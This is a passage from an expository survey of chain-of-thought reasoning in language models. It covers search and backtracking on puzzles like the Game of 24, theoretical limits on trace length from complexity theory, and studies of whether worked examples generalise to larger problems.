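| Method | Letters correct, percent | Words correct, percent | Puzzles solved, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 38.7 | 14 | 0 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 40.6 | 15.6 | 1 percent of attempts |
| Search | 78 | 60 | 4 |
| Search without pruning | 65.4 | 41.5 | 1 |
| Search without backtracking | 54.6 | 20 | 1 |

Without backtracking, the share of correct words fell from 60 to 20 percent, close to the level of plain prompting. This is the paper's most direct evidence that backtracking matters. However, this version also had at most 20 steps instead of 100 and could overwrite words it had already placed, so the test isn't quite clean, and some of the loss may come from the shorter run. With 20 puzzles, the differences in the last column amount to a few puzzles either way.

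Pruning helped on average but sometimes threw away the solution. For example, the model took "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the program found the correct grid for four puzzles, three of which the full version failed to solve, but it returned the correct grid for only one. The full version would have solved seven puzzles if it had always returned the best grid it found. The model's judgement limits this kind of search, even when the program keeps careful records.

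The third task in "Tree of Thoughts" was to write a passage of four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence. The model wrote five plans and voted for the best, then did the same with five passages. Human readers preferred the result to a chain-of-thought version in 41 of 100 pairs, and preferred the chain-of-thought version in 21. A clumsy plan can still lead to a complete passage, so this is better evidence for the value of choosing among drafts than for the value of search.

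### Correct steps in the wrong direction

The Game of 24 mixes arithmetic with choice, which makes it hard to tell which of the two went wrong in a trace. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, had already separated them using logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists rules about made-up creatures, such as "Every impus is a dumpus", and the model must decide whether a statement about one creature is true. Because the sentences are regular, a program could translate the model's trace into formal logic and check every step. The prompt held eight worked examples, and the main model was text-davinci-002.

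On puzzles that need five steps, 93.2 percent of the model's steps were strictly valid, but it still often failed. Saparov and He found that the first departure from the correct proof in a wrong trace was usually a valid step that led away from the goal.

In one puzzle, Alex is a zumpus and the question is whether Alex is hot. The model correctly worked out that Alex is a tumpus, a wumpus, an impus and a dumpus. It could then apply the rule that no dumpus is hot, which settles the question, or the rule that dumpuses are vumpuses. It chose the second, reached a numpus, ran out of rules, invented one, and finally returned to where it had started. It concluded that Alex is feisty and answered "True". Two rules had also applied at each of the four earlier creatures, where moving on to the next creature had been right every time, and the model seems to have simply kept doing that.

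A wrong step does less harm in these puzzles than in the Game of 24, where each move uses up two numbers. Here every earlier fact still holds, so the model could return to it at any point. It sometimes did, but the longer it had been off the correct path, the less likely it was to come back. Real-world knowledge hid this weakness. When the puzzles used true statements about real animals, the model did much better, and its accuracy no longer dropped between three steps and five.

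Sampling didn't help here either. Saparov and He drew 40 traces for each of 100 puzzles and chose the most probable proof, which was correct 56 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent for a single trace. In the failures they inspected, the model gave the wrong proof a higher probability than the right one. The same preference for a wrong path would explain why failures in the Game of 24 cluster. Exemplars that showed a search with wrong turns and backtracking made no significant difference, at 55 percent. However, *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) later built a method on exemplars of that kind.

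### Logic grids and accumulated errors

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house. One exemplar has three houses and three people, each with a favourite sport and a car. Arnold lives in the third house, Eric loves basketball, and the people who love tennis and soccer are neighbours. Eric must therefore live at one end of the row, and since Arnold has the third house, Eric has the first.

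GPT-4's accuracy on these puzzles fell from near perfect to near zero as the number of houses and attributes grew. Exemplars that gave only the solution did not help. Exemplars with written steps helped at most sizes, but the benefit shrank to nothing on the largest puzzles. Dziri and colleagues generated these steps with a solver that tries the clues, alone and in combination, until some set of them fills a cell. The exemplar records only the combination that worked, so it leaves out the failed attempts, as the three equations in the Game of 24 do.

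The group also checked the traces step by step. Early steps were nearly always right, and the share of fully correct ones then dropped sharply. Later mistakes came more often from a wrong value earlier in the trace than from a fresh error. Dziri and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why this should happen. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong and *c* the largest chance that a trace which has gone wrong gets back on track at the next step. The probability $s_n$ of being right after *n* steps then satisfies

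$$s_n \le (1 - \epsilon - c)\, s_{n-1} + c$$

As the trace gets longer, this upper limit falls towards *c*/(*c* + ε), where *c* is the chance of recovery and ε is the chance of error. With a 1 percent chance of recovery and a 5 percent chance of error, it approaches about 17 percent.

The argument assumes that a model rarely recovers from an error. Dziri and colleagues justify this by noting that a calculation that starts from a wrong number will seldom reach the right result by luck. That is reasonable for a model that never revisits its earlier steps. But a solver that backtracks recovers deliberately, and if it did so half the time, the same formula would allow about 91 percent accuracy. This estimate doesn't cover how long the trace would have to be to include the backtracking.

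### Later models on the same game

Reasoning models do much better on the Game of 24 than GPT-4 did in a single trace, but in 2025 they still failed many games. In *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), OpenAI's o1 solved 73 percent of an easier set and 27 percent of a harder one. It rarely made arithmetic mistakes. More often, it gave up and declared that no solution existed, though every game had one. A repeat in March 2025 with four reasoning models showed no great improvement, and some of them now kept writing until they crashed or gave up.

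*A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) tested three reasoning models that September on games of two levels of difficulty. The scores are in percent.

| Model | Easier games | Harder games | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 65 | 76 |
| o3 | 85 | 22 | 54 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62 | 32 | 47 |

*PEA* (2025) reports that o1 solved 60 of the 100 games that had been hardest for tree of thoughts, while a method that uses a program to enumerate the possible expressions solved all 100.

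Newer figures are higher, but they come from different sets of games and can't be compared directly with these. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 99.2 percent when a separately trained component chose how it approached each problem, and it needed little more than one attempt per game. External search has also improved. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) solved 81 percent with about 15,300 tokens per game. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) works backward from 24 as well as forward from the four numbers, which saves time because the two searches can meet in the middle.

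*ChainSearch* (2026) uses a larger version of the game, with six numbers and a target that varies. This version has about 12 million solvable games, and an upper bound on the number of positions per game is more than 5,400 times the bound for the four-number game. Deciding whether the target can be reached is NP-complete when the number of inputs isn't fixed.

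## How long must a written trace be to solve a search problem?

A solver that backtracks can recover from its mistakes, but every wrong step and every backtrack makes a written trace longer. Theorists have worked out how much a transformer gains from a trace of a given length. Their results also limit how much a trace can help with search problems such as the Game of 24 generalized to any number of inputs.

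### What a written token adds

The number of layers in a transformer limits how many dependent steps it can carry out for one token, but each time it writes down a result, it can use all its layers again to continue from there.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved an early theorem about arithmetic and equations in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot give the answers directly unless its size grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's length n, such as n² or n⁵. But a transformer of constant size is enough if it writes out the derivation.

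Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, generalised this with Boolean circuits. These are networks of gates that take true-or-false values and return another. A circuit for "y and not x" has two gates, one that reverses x and one that checks whether both of its inputs are true. A transformer can write the result of the first gate as a token, then look back at that token and at y and write the result of the second. One token per gate is enough for larger circuits too, which gives

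$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n)]$$

The left side is the set of problems that circuits with about T(n) gates can solve for inputs of length n, where T is a polynomial. The right side is the set of problems that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve with about T(n) written steps.

Very short traces add almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. Ten yes-or-no tokens allow only 1,024 traces, so for an input of about a thousand symbols, a circuit could check them all in parallel and keep the one that fits. Li and colleagues used this argument to prove that a trace whose length grows like the logarithm of the input length doesn't let a transformer solve any problem that shallow circuits can't.

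They also trained small transformers to compute the combined effect of a long series of shuffles of five objects. Without a trace, the models mostly scored about 20 percent, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. Only the models that wrote the order after each shuffle did well. They also gave some models these intermediate orders as extra training targets without letting them read the orders back as input. These models did worse than the ones that wrote a trace, so the extra information in the training data doesn't explain the gain.

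### From trace length to computing time

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared traces with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. They proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

The left-hand part means that a transformer can carry out t(n) steps of a Turing machine by writing t(n) tokens. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read a tape cell, the transformer looks back for the latest token that records a write to that cell.

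The right-hand part of the formula means that an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer without much more work. For each token, the computer goes through all the earlier ones, so the time for the whole trace grows roughly with the square of the text's length. The tilde means that the formula leaves out small logarithmic factors.

The table gives the consequences for different trace lengths. The gains over having no trace depend on standard but unproven conjectures about circuits.

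| Length of trace | What a transformer can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Problems that very shallow circuits can solve | Whether most of n votes are "yes" |
| About log n | Little or nothing more | Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem that gains |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed set of states can track | The order of five objects after n shuffles |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists in a network of one-way links | Getting from one airport to another by direct flights |
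| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Solving a set of linear equations |

P is the class of problems a computer can decide in a number of steps at most polynomial in the input length. The match in the last row is exact because squaring a polynomial gives another polynomial. Even so, Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large model for that many tokens is probably impractical.

Li and colleagues get P/poly, a somewhat larger class than P, because they allow a different transformer for each input length. A language model uses the same weights for inputs of every length, so P is the better guide.

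Merrill and Sabharwal also assumed idealised attention and a slightly modified network design. Later theorists have relaxed some of these assumptions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists a proof that transformers with the kind of attention used in practice can simulate any Turing machine if their traces can be arbitrarily long.

### P, NP and NP-hard problems

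A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a proof of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. If the question is whether an acceptable seating plan exists, the proof is the plan itself. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody has proved that NP contains anything outside P, but most researchers believe it does.

A problem is NP-hard if a computer can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-hard problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. An NP-complete problem, such as the seating plan with guests who dislike each other, is both NP-hard and in NP.

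Suppose some model solved every case of an NP-hard problem with traces of n³ tokens. An ordinary computer could simulate the model in about n⁶ steps, which is still polynomial, so the problem, and therefore everything in NP, would be in P. So unless P equals NP, no model can solve every case of an NP-hard problem with traces of polynomial length.

This argument doesn't depend on what the trace contains. It also applies to models trained to search, and adding a fixed set of worked examples to the prompt doesn't change it. An external search that calls the model a polynomial number of times has the same limit, because all the calls together still take polynomial time.

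### A formula with 20 variables

3-SAT is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. The task is to decide whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause joins three variables with "or", and any of them may have a "not" in front.

A formula with 20 variables has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible assignments, but an answer is only 20 values long. Checking an answer against 80 clauses takes at most 240 lookups. A trace that wrote out every assignment in full would need about 21 million tokens, roughly 80 times the 256,000-token context window (the most text a model can take in at once) that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example.

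Backtracking shortens the trace by abandoning an assignment before it is complete. The following formula has four variables and five clauses, with ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

$$(a \lor b \lor c) \land (a \lor b \lor \lnot c) \land (a \lor \lnot b \lor d) \land (a \lor \lnot b \lor \lnot d) \land (\lnot a \lor b \lor c)$$

| Choice | What follows |
|---|---|
| a false, b false | Clause 1 needs c to be true and clause 2 needs it to be false: dead end |
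| a false, b true | Clause 3 needs d to be true and clause 4 needs it to be false: dead end |
| a true, b false | Clause 5 needs c to be true, and then all five clauses hold |

A solver that tried the 16 assignments in order, starting with every variable false, would reach a solution at the eleventh, whereas this trace has three lines. The saving grows with the number of variables. If the same five clauses were part of a formula with 20 variables, each dead end would rule out 262,144 assignments, and the two together would rule out half of the total.

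Pruning helps even in the worst case, but not enough. Take any clause that the choices so far have not yet made true. Either its first part is true, or its first part is false and its second is true, or only its third part is true. These cases settle one, two and three variables, so the number of branches B(n) for n variables is at most

$$B(n) \le B(n-1) + B(n-2) + B(n-3)$$

For 20 variables this comes to at most 223,317 branches, about a fifth of all assignments, and for 40 variables at most about 44 billion. Each extra variable multiplies the bound by about 1.84 instead of 2. Better methods have lowered this factor, but nobody has found one that takes polynomial time in every case.

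Many researchers make a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the worst cases of 3-SAT take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The inclusions that Merrill and Sabharwal proved imply that if a problem takes at least T steps on a computer, a trace of much fewer than √T tokens can't solve it, because a computer could imitate such a trace in fewer than T steps. Since the square root of an exponential is still exponential, the hypothesis implies that traces for the worst cases of 3-SAT must also grow exponentially with the number of variables.

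Kolaitis and Sengupta cite 2025 work by Bavandpour and colleagues, who proved lower bounds on the number of written steps needed to solve several natural algorithmic problems. The proofs apply to transformers with hard attention, a simplified form of attention in which the model uses only the highest-scoring tokens.

All these limits concern the worst case as problems grow, and many cases in practice are easy. A formula with few clauses usually has many solutions, and one with very many clauses tends to lead to a contradiction after a few choices. The wedding planners' software found an acceptable plan for 107 guests, though the general problem is NP-complete.

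The theorems also don't apply to puzzles of a fixed size. The 3,888 sequences of moves in a four-number Game of 24 share their opening moves, so a complete search only has to write down 4,572 moves. At ten tokens each, that is about 46,000 tokens. NP-hardness therefore can't explain why GPT-4 did so badly on these games in a single trace.

### Long answers and large searches

A problem can need a long trace without needing search. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take at least 32,767.

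A simple rule determines every move. On every other move, the smallest disk goes one peg further, always in the same direction. On the remaining moves, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. One can even work out a move without knowing the earlier ones. If 2 divides the move number k times, the disk that moves is the (k + 1)th smallest. Since 20,000 is 2⁵ × 625, the sixth-smallest disk moves on move 20,000.

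Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, makes this point against a study that measured puzzle difficulty by the number of moves. Lawsen gives the Tower of Hanoi a branching factor of 1, meaning only one option at each step. That is right only for a player who knows the rule. Anyone else faces a search problem, with up to three legal moves at any point and 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, possible positions of the disks.

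In Blocks World, a player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving one block at a time. Putting every block on the table and then building the pattern takes at most two moves per block and requires no search. Finding the shortest solution, however, is NP-hard. With ten blocks on the table, there are 90 possible first moves, and it may be hard to tell which of them starts a shortest solution.

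Models can therefore fail on the two kinds of problem for different reasons. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that has the rule can still make a mistake somewhere in a very long text. To have an even chance of writing all 32,767 moves correctly, without going back to fix mistakes, it must average no more than about one error per 47,000 moves. At Lawsen's figure of ten tokens per move, the answer would be about 328,000 tokens long. The answer to a 3-SAT problem with 20 variables takes only a few words, but it is hard to find.

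### A theorem that counts one branch

Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Unsolvable*, state a result that appears to lift the limit for search problems. They consider exemplars in the style of "Algorithm of Thoughts", or AoT, which show a search with its guesses, its dead ends and its returns. For ordinary chain-of-thought prompting they repeat the result of Merrill and Sabharwal, and for search-style exemplars they add a new one:

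$$\mathsf{CoT}(\mathrm{poly}(n)) = \mathsf{P} \qquad\qquad \mathsf{AoT}(\mathrm{poly}(n)) = \mathsf{NP}$$

Taken at face value, this would mean that exemplars of a different style let a model solve NP-hard problems in short traces.

But the chain-of-thought formula counts every token the model writes, while the AoT formula counts only those on the branch that leads to the solution and allows the whole search to take exponentially more. In the 3-SAT example, the successful branch consists of 20 values and a check of the clauses, perhaps a few hundred tokens. The rejected branches, which may number in the hundreds of thousands, don't count. Xia and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the classification rests on "the length of the specific path, not the effort to find it".

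An ordinary depth-first search program can erase a failed attempt from memory, so it needs to hold only the 20 current values. A model that searches in a single trace can't erase what it has written, so every abandoned branch adds to the trace's length. When all these tokens are counted, a search-style trace has the same limit as any other trace. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve the problems in P and no others.

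The proof also has a gap. To show that AoT stays within NP, Xia and colleagues use the successful branch as the proof to be checked. A computer checks, token by token, that the model would have written each token given the input and the earlier tokens of that branch. But if the model always wrote the next correct token from those alone, the computer could produce the whole branch itself in polynomial time, and the problem would be in P. Together with the other half of their proof, this would make P equal to NP, which Xia and colleagues assume to be false.

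The results for longer traces fit the arithmetic above better. If a trace may grow exponentially with the length of the input, a transformer can decide every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, including every problem in NP. For 3-SAT, the trace can go through all the assignments.

Xia and colleagues present the theorems as an explanation for why search-style exemplars raised some models' scores on NP-hard tasks in their experiments. They also suggest that models tend to make good guesses early in a search and so often finish long before they would have tried everything. This second explanation is more plausible, but it concerns typical cases, so worst-case theorems neither support nor contradict it.

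### What the proofs leave open

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their limits hold for anything a model could learn. Their constructions show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

In Li and colleagues' proof, the vector that marks a token's position in the text also stores which gate comes next and where its inputs are. Someone who already knows the right circuit has to build it into the network, which is very different from training a language model on ordinary text.

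Some theorists now study learning directly, as in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025). According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Jiang and colleagues proved that transformers with traces are as powerful as Turing machines even when limited to the transformers that an idealised learning procedure would find, given all the examples up to some length. Real training does not follow that procedure. The transformers that Feng and colleagues and Li and colleagues trained did learn to write correct steps, but from large numbers of written solutions to one kind of task.

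In principle, a prompt can get a transformer to carry out a search. Some Turing machines can run any program written on their tape, so by Merrill and Sabharwal's construction there is a single transformer that could carry out whatever procedure its prompt describes. Theory therefore doesn't rule out that worked examples teach a model to backtrack, but whether the weights of an actual language model allow this is a question for experiments.

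The theorems only partly explain how models do on small problems. For the coin puzzle from 2022, Li and colleagues' results imply that a transformer that calculates with a fixed number of digits can't tell, without a trace, whether an arbitrarily long list contains an odd or an even number of flips. They don't explain why PaLM, with standard prompting, answered correctly for two people but could only guess for three.

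But the coin-flip problem involved only three people, not an arbitrarily long list. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer with d layers can handle problems of this type up to a size that grows exponentially with d. The network can combine neighbouring items in pairs, then combine the pairs, halving the list every few layers. PaLM had far more layers than it needed for three coin flips, so its failure must come from what it had learned to do in a single pass.

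## Do worked examples teach a procedure that carries over to larger problems?

A prompt has room for only a few solved problems, usually small ones, so exemplars are most useful if the model can apply the same method to bigger problems. Wei and colleagues found some sign of this when PaLM handled four-word names after seeing exemplars with two-word names. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tried much longer problems and concluded that exemplars do not teach models a general procedure. They relied mainly on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, because a simple procedure solves it at any size.

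### Blocksworld and the five prompts

Blocksworld is a standard test in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. A hand can hold one block at a time. It can pick up any block with nothing on top of it and put it on the table or on another uncovered block. The planner receives the blocks' starting positions and a list of goal conditions, such as "red on blue" and "blue on green".

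Stechly and colleagues used 261 problems of the easiest kind, which they call table-to-stack. Every block starts on the table, and the goal is a single stack. For the three blocks above, the hand picks up blue, puts it on green, picks up red and puts it on blue. A stack of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) actions, so three blocks take 4 and twenty take 38. The only difficulty is building from the bottom. If the hand starts by putting red on blue, which the rules allow, it can't move blue until it has taken red off.

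The group wrote five prompts. They differ in how many kinds of problem the method in the prompt would solve.

| Prompt | What it contains | Where the method applies |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Only the instruction to think step by step | Any problem |
| Progression proof | A plan in which each action comes with the position before it, the reason the rules allow it and the position after it | Any planning problem |
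| General algorithm | Solved problems in which the hand puts every block on the table and then builds the goal | Any Blocksworld problem |
| Stacking | Solved table-to-stack problems | Table-to-stack problems |
| Alphabetical stacking | Solved table-to-stack problems whose goal follows a fixed order of the blocks | Table-to-stack problems with that order |

If a model can learn a procedure from worked examples, examples of the general algorithm should be enough for it to solve all 261 problems, and the height of the stack should make little difference.

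### Which prompt worked best?

GPT-4 solved 3.8 percent of the problems without exemplars and 59.3 percent with the stacking prompt, the most specific prompt that fits all 261 problems. With that prompt, accuracy fell quickly once the stacks were taller than those in the exemplars. Stechly and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompts bring a meaningful improvement only when they are extremely specific to the class of problem, and that even this improvement does not last as the problems grow.

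The reported scores support the point about size better than the point about specificity. With the general-algorithm prompt, GPT-4 solved 51.3 percent of problems, more than thirteen times its score without exemplars. Claude 3 Opus solved 37.1 percent with the general-algorithm prompt and 24.5 percent with the stacking prompt.

The group gives no error bars, but the problem counts allow a rough check. GPT-4 solved about 134 problems with the general algorithm and 155 with the stacking prompt. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 16. Claude 3 Opus solved about 97 with the general algorithm and 64 with the stacking prompt, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 600. These odds are only approximate because both prompts were tested on the same problems, but the clearer difference is the one for Claude 3 Opus, which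 favours the general prompt.

The summary is defensible if "specific" means specific to Blocksworld rather than suited to any planning problem, but that meaning includes a method that works for every arrangement of blocks, which most people would call a general procedure for the puzzle. The general prompt and the stacking prompt are also more alike in practice than their names suggest. When all the blocks start on the table, there is nothing to unstack, so the general algorithm reduces to its second half, which is the stacking procedure.

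### A procedure that needs no search

Building a Blocksworld stack from the bottom requires no search because the goal determines each action, and the resulting plan is the shortest one. Blocksworld also has no dead ends, unlike the Game of 24, because the hand can undo any action.

GPT-4 therefore fails on tall stacks because it doesn't follow a fixed procedure for long enough. Poor choices can't explain much of the trouble, since a short rule settles every choice. Its failures in the Game of 24 must have a different cause, because a game has only three steps and most traces had already lost after the first.

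The Blocksworld result comes from table-to-stack problems, which are too narrow a test to show that language models can't plan, though some writers cite it as evidence of this. Models trained to reason have since done far better on the puzzle. But the result also gives reason to doubt that worked examples of search would carry over to larger problems. A written search needs the same careful bookkeeping as a fixed procedure, usually over more steps, and the model also has to choose well.

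### Coins, letters and sums at greater length

Stechly and colleagues then built longer versions of three tasks from earlier work on chain of thought. In the coin task, accuracy stayed above 90 percent up to about 30 steps. In the letter task, where the model joins the last letters of the words in a list, accuracy collapsed as the lists grew. It also collapsed in the arithmetic task, where the model has to reduce nested expressions such as 3 × (9 − (5 + 2)) to a single digit.

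The coin result is evidence against the simplest explanation of the other results, that 30 steps are too many. The tasks differ in how much the model has to keep track of from one step to the next. For a coin, it needs only the side that is showing, or the number of flips so far. For letters, it needs its place in the list and an answer that gets longer with every word. For nested sums, it needs all of the expression that remains.

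Exemplars with incorrect reasoning worked nearly as well as correct ones in these tests, as Wang and colleagues had found on word problems in 2022. The models therefore probably got little of their procedure from the exemplars. On the coin problems, they evidently already had a procedure that still worked on longer problems.

### Do small mistakes add up?

The obvious explanation for the collapse in arithmetic is that small risks of error accumulate from step to step, as Dziri and colleagues argued for logic grids. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right and never recovers from a mistake has an even chance of a fully correct trace after 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance after 693 steps.

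Stechly and colleagues tested whether accumulating error was the cause by giving the models 118 single-operation sums. All the models scored 100 percent, so the group concluded that it was not.

There are 118 arithmetic problems that use two digits from 1 to 9 and have a result in the same range: 36 additions, 36 subtractions, 23 multiplications and 23 exact divisions. So the group evidently tried every problem of this kind, and the models answered them all correctly.

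A step in a long trace involves more than a sum. To reduce 3 × (9 − (5 + 2)), a model has to find the innermost bracket, work out 7, and write the rest again as 3 × (9 − 7). An expression with 30 operations has 31 numbers. If the model rewrites it after every operation, it copies 435 numbers in all, along with the signs and brackets. If it miscopied one number in a thousand and made no other errors, it would get about 65 percent of such expressions right. None of the 118 sums requires finding a bracket or copying the rest of an expression.

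A sum may also be harder in the middle of a long text than on its own. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so they only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps rose. Larger models could carry out many more steps than small ones, even when the small ones were nearly perfect at a single step. Perfect scores on isolated steps therefore don't reliably predict a model's performance at step 30, and the estimates above, which assume the same risk at every step, are too optimistic.

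Getting every sum right rules out only one source of accumulating error. Whether another source explains the collapse depends on where the traces first go wrong. A step-by-step check like the one Dziri and colleagues made could find that point, which a score on the final answer doesn't show.

### Exemplars that spell out every operation

Two years before the Blocksworld study, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, found worked examples that did carry over to much longer problems. They worked mainly on addition, using Codex, an OpenAI model that Wei and colleagues had also tested.

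They started from the idea that ordinary exemplars leave the procedure ambiguous. In 182 + 376, worked from the right, the first column gives 2 + 6 = 8 with no carry, and the second gives 8 + 7 = 15 with a carry of 1. A reader who knows addition sees that the rule is to carry when the sum is above 9, but the example fits other rules equally well, such as always carrying from the second column.

Their remedy, algorithmic prompting, is to write out every step in full. The exemplar turns each number into a list of digits and counts them. For each column, it gives one equation for the sum and another for the carry, with an explanation in words. Each new step also repeats all the digits still to be added, so the model always takes the last digit in the list. Otherwise the model would have to find, for example, the seventh digit from the right, and the group found that this kind of lookup noticeably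 lowered accuracy.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the greatest lengths compared. In the parity task, the model must say whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones, and length is the number of items in the list. In the other tasks, length is the number of digits in the answer.

| Task | Longest exemplar | Length tested | Algorithmic prompt | Best other prompt |
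|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 | 19 | 90.5 | 9.5 |
| Subtraction | 5 | 14 | 65.6 | 16.7 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 7 | 79.7 | 5.5 |
| Parity | 8 | 20 | 95.0 | 50.0 |

The addition result is the most impressive. With three exemplars whose answers had at most 5 digits, Codex solved 90.5 percent of problems with 19-digit answers, which means it got about 99.5 percent of the columns right. The tests stopped at 19 digits only because longer problems did not fit in Codex's 8,000-token context. The multiplication result is weak evidence about length, since the test problems went just one digit beyond the exemplars. On parity, accuracy was around 80 percent for lists of up to 30, while accuracy with the other prompts had fallen to chance by about length 5.

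Prompt length alone does not explain the gain. When the group lengthened a standard prompt with plain questions and answers to match the length of the algorithmic one, performance on a mixture of addition and subtraction did not improve.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the model was following the exemplars. Accuracy fell slightly when a minority of the steps in the worked additions were wrong, but it fell to nearly zero when they put the same kind of mistake into every step. Incorrect exemplars did much less harm in the other studies, probably because those exemplars were less detailed. A model given a loose trace about chocolates or coins can fill in the method from its training and ignore a bad step, but it has little room to do so when the trace prescribes every operation.

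### Where the additions went wrong

Zhou and colleagues checked the additions that Codex got wrong and recorded which operations had failed. None contained a wrong digit sum, but in 54 percent of them the model had miscopied the remaining digits of the second number at some point. Most errors came early in the trace, when the lists still to be copied were longest, and few came in the later steps, where the model had gone past the length of the exemplars.

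Codex got every digit sum in these traces right and still gave some wrong answers, because of small errors in copying and other bookkeeping. That counts against the inference from the 118 sums. This was a different model on a different task, so the result doesn't settle what went wrong in the nested expressions, but those expressions require more copying of the same kind.

In Blocksworld, a stacking exemplar that recopied the unfinished part of the goal at every step might also help models with tall stacks. To extend a stack, a model has to find the condition that names the current top block, and that condition's position in the list changes each time. Zhou and colleagues removed a similar lookup from addition. The extra copying would introduce errors of its own, though.

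### What the detail costs

Algorithmic prompts are specific in the way Stechly and colleagues describe. The researchers who wrote the addition prompt had to write new exemplars for each further task. For combined addition and subtraction, the best results required exemplars for every combination of positive and negative numbers. In both studies, then, the exemplars had to fit the class of problem closely. Their results differ on problems larger than those shown, where the addition result shows that accuracy need not collapse.

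The detailed steps can also interfere with other reasoning. Zhou and colleagues took GSM8K problems that need only addition and put the addition procedure inside the exemplars' solutions. Codex then became much worse at working out what to add. Putting a short plan at the start of each solution partly restored its performance.

Splitting the job between two copies of the model worked better. One copy wrote the solution and passed each sum to the other, which had the addition exemplars in its prompt. On problems with large numbers, this raised the share of correct answers from 27.4 to 55.8 percent. Nearly all the sums were now right, but the share of solutions with a correct set-up still fell from 70.6 to 57.7 percent, apparently because the special markers for handing over a sum disrupted the reasoning around them.

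### Training on traces of a single length

Nobody outside the companies that build large models knows exactly what the models were trained on, so it is hard to say whether a test problem is new to them. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by training their own models from scratch on an artificial task, with full control over the data.

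The task uses strings of four letters and two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. When told to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, the model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer. The standard model has only four layers, and the group repeated the main tests with models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters.

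The models learned the task perfectly and failed as soon as the length changed. After training on strings of four letters, they got every string of four right and none of two, three, five or six. They tended to add or drop letters until the string had the length they knew. The number of operations had a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two ordinary language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on problems with two operations:

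| Operations in the problem | LLaMA3-8B, percent right | Qwen3-14B, percent right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (as in training) | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.26 |

Accumulating error can't explain the failures in the first row, because a problem with one operation is the second half of a problem these models solve perfectly. The models had learned to write two steps regardless of the question.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data, and call it a "brittle mirage" outside them. They back this with a theorem, which in simplified form reads

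$$R_{\text{test}} \le R_{\text{train}} + \Lambda \cdot \Delta + \text{sampling error}$$

Here R is the average error on the test or training data, Δ measures how much the two kinds of data differ, and Λ is a constant. The theorem only sets an upper limit on the error, so it is consistent with a model doing either badly or perfectly on unfamiliar data. The evidence for brittleness therefore has to come from the experiments.

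These experiments are narrower than the conclusion. Training only on two-step problems doesn't show a model that the number of steps can vary. When the group split the training text into pieces of varying length, the models handled new lengths better, and a few examples of an unseen kind were often enough to teach it. Large language models already train on text of widely varying lengths. The experiments also put no worked examples in the prompt. They show what happens when training changes the weights to fit one length. LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B might have done better with their original weights and a few worked examples, though the group reports that they answered at random before fine-tuning.

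### Objections to the small-model design

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke argues that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to tell us anything about reasoning models, which became possible only once the underlying models were good enough. The larger models in the study failed in the same way, which weakens this objection. It still has some force, because fine-tuning on two-step traces is very different from training a reasoning model.

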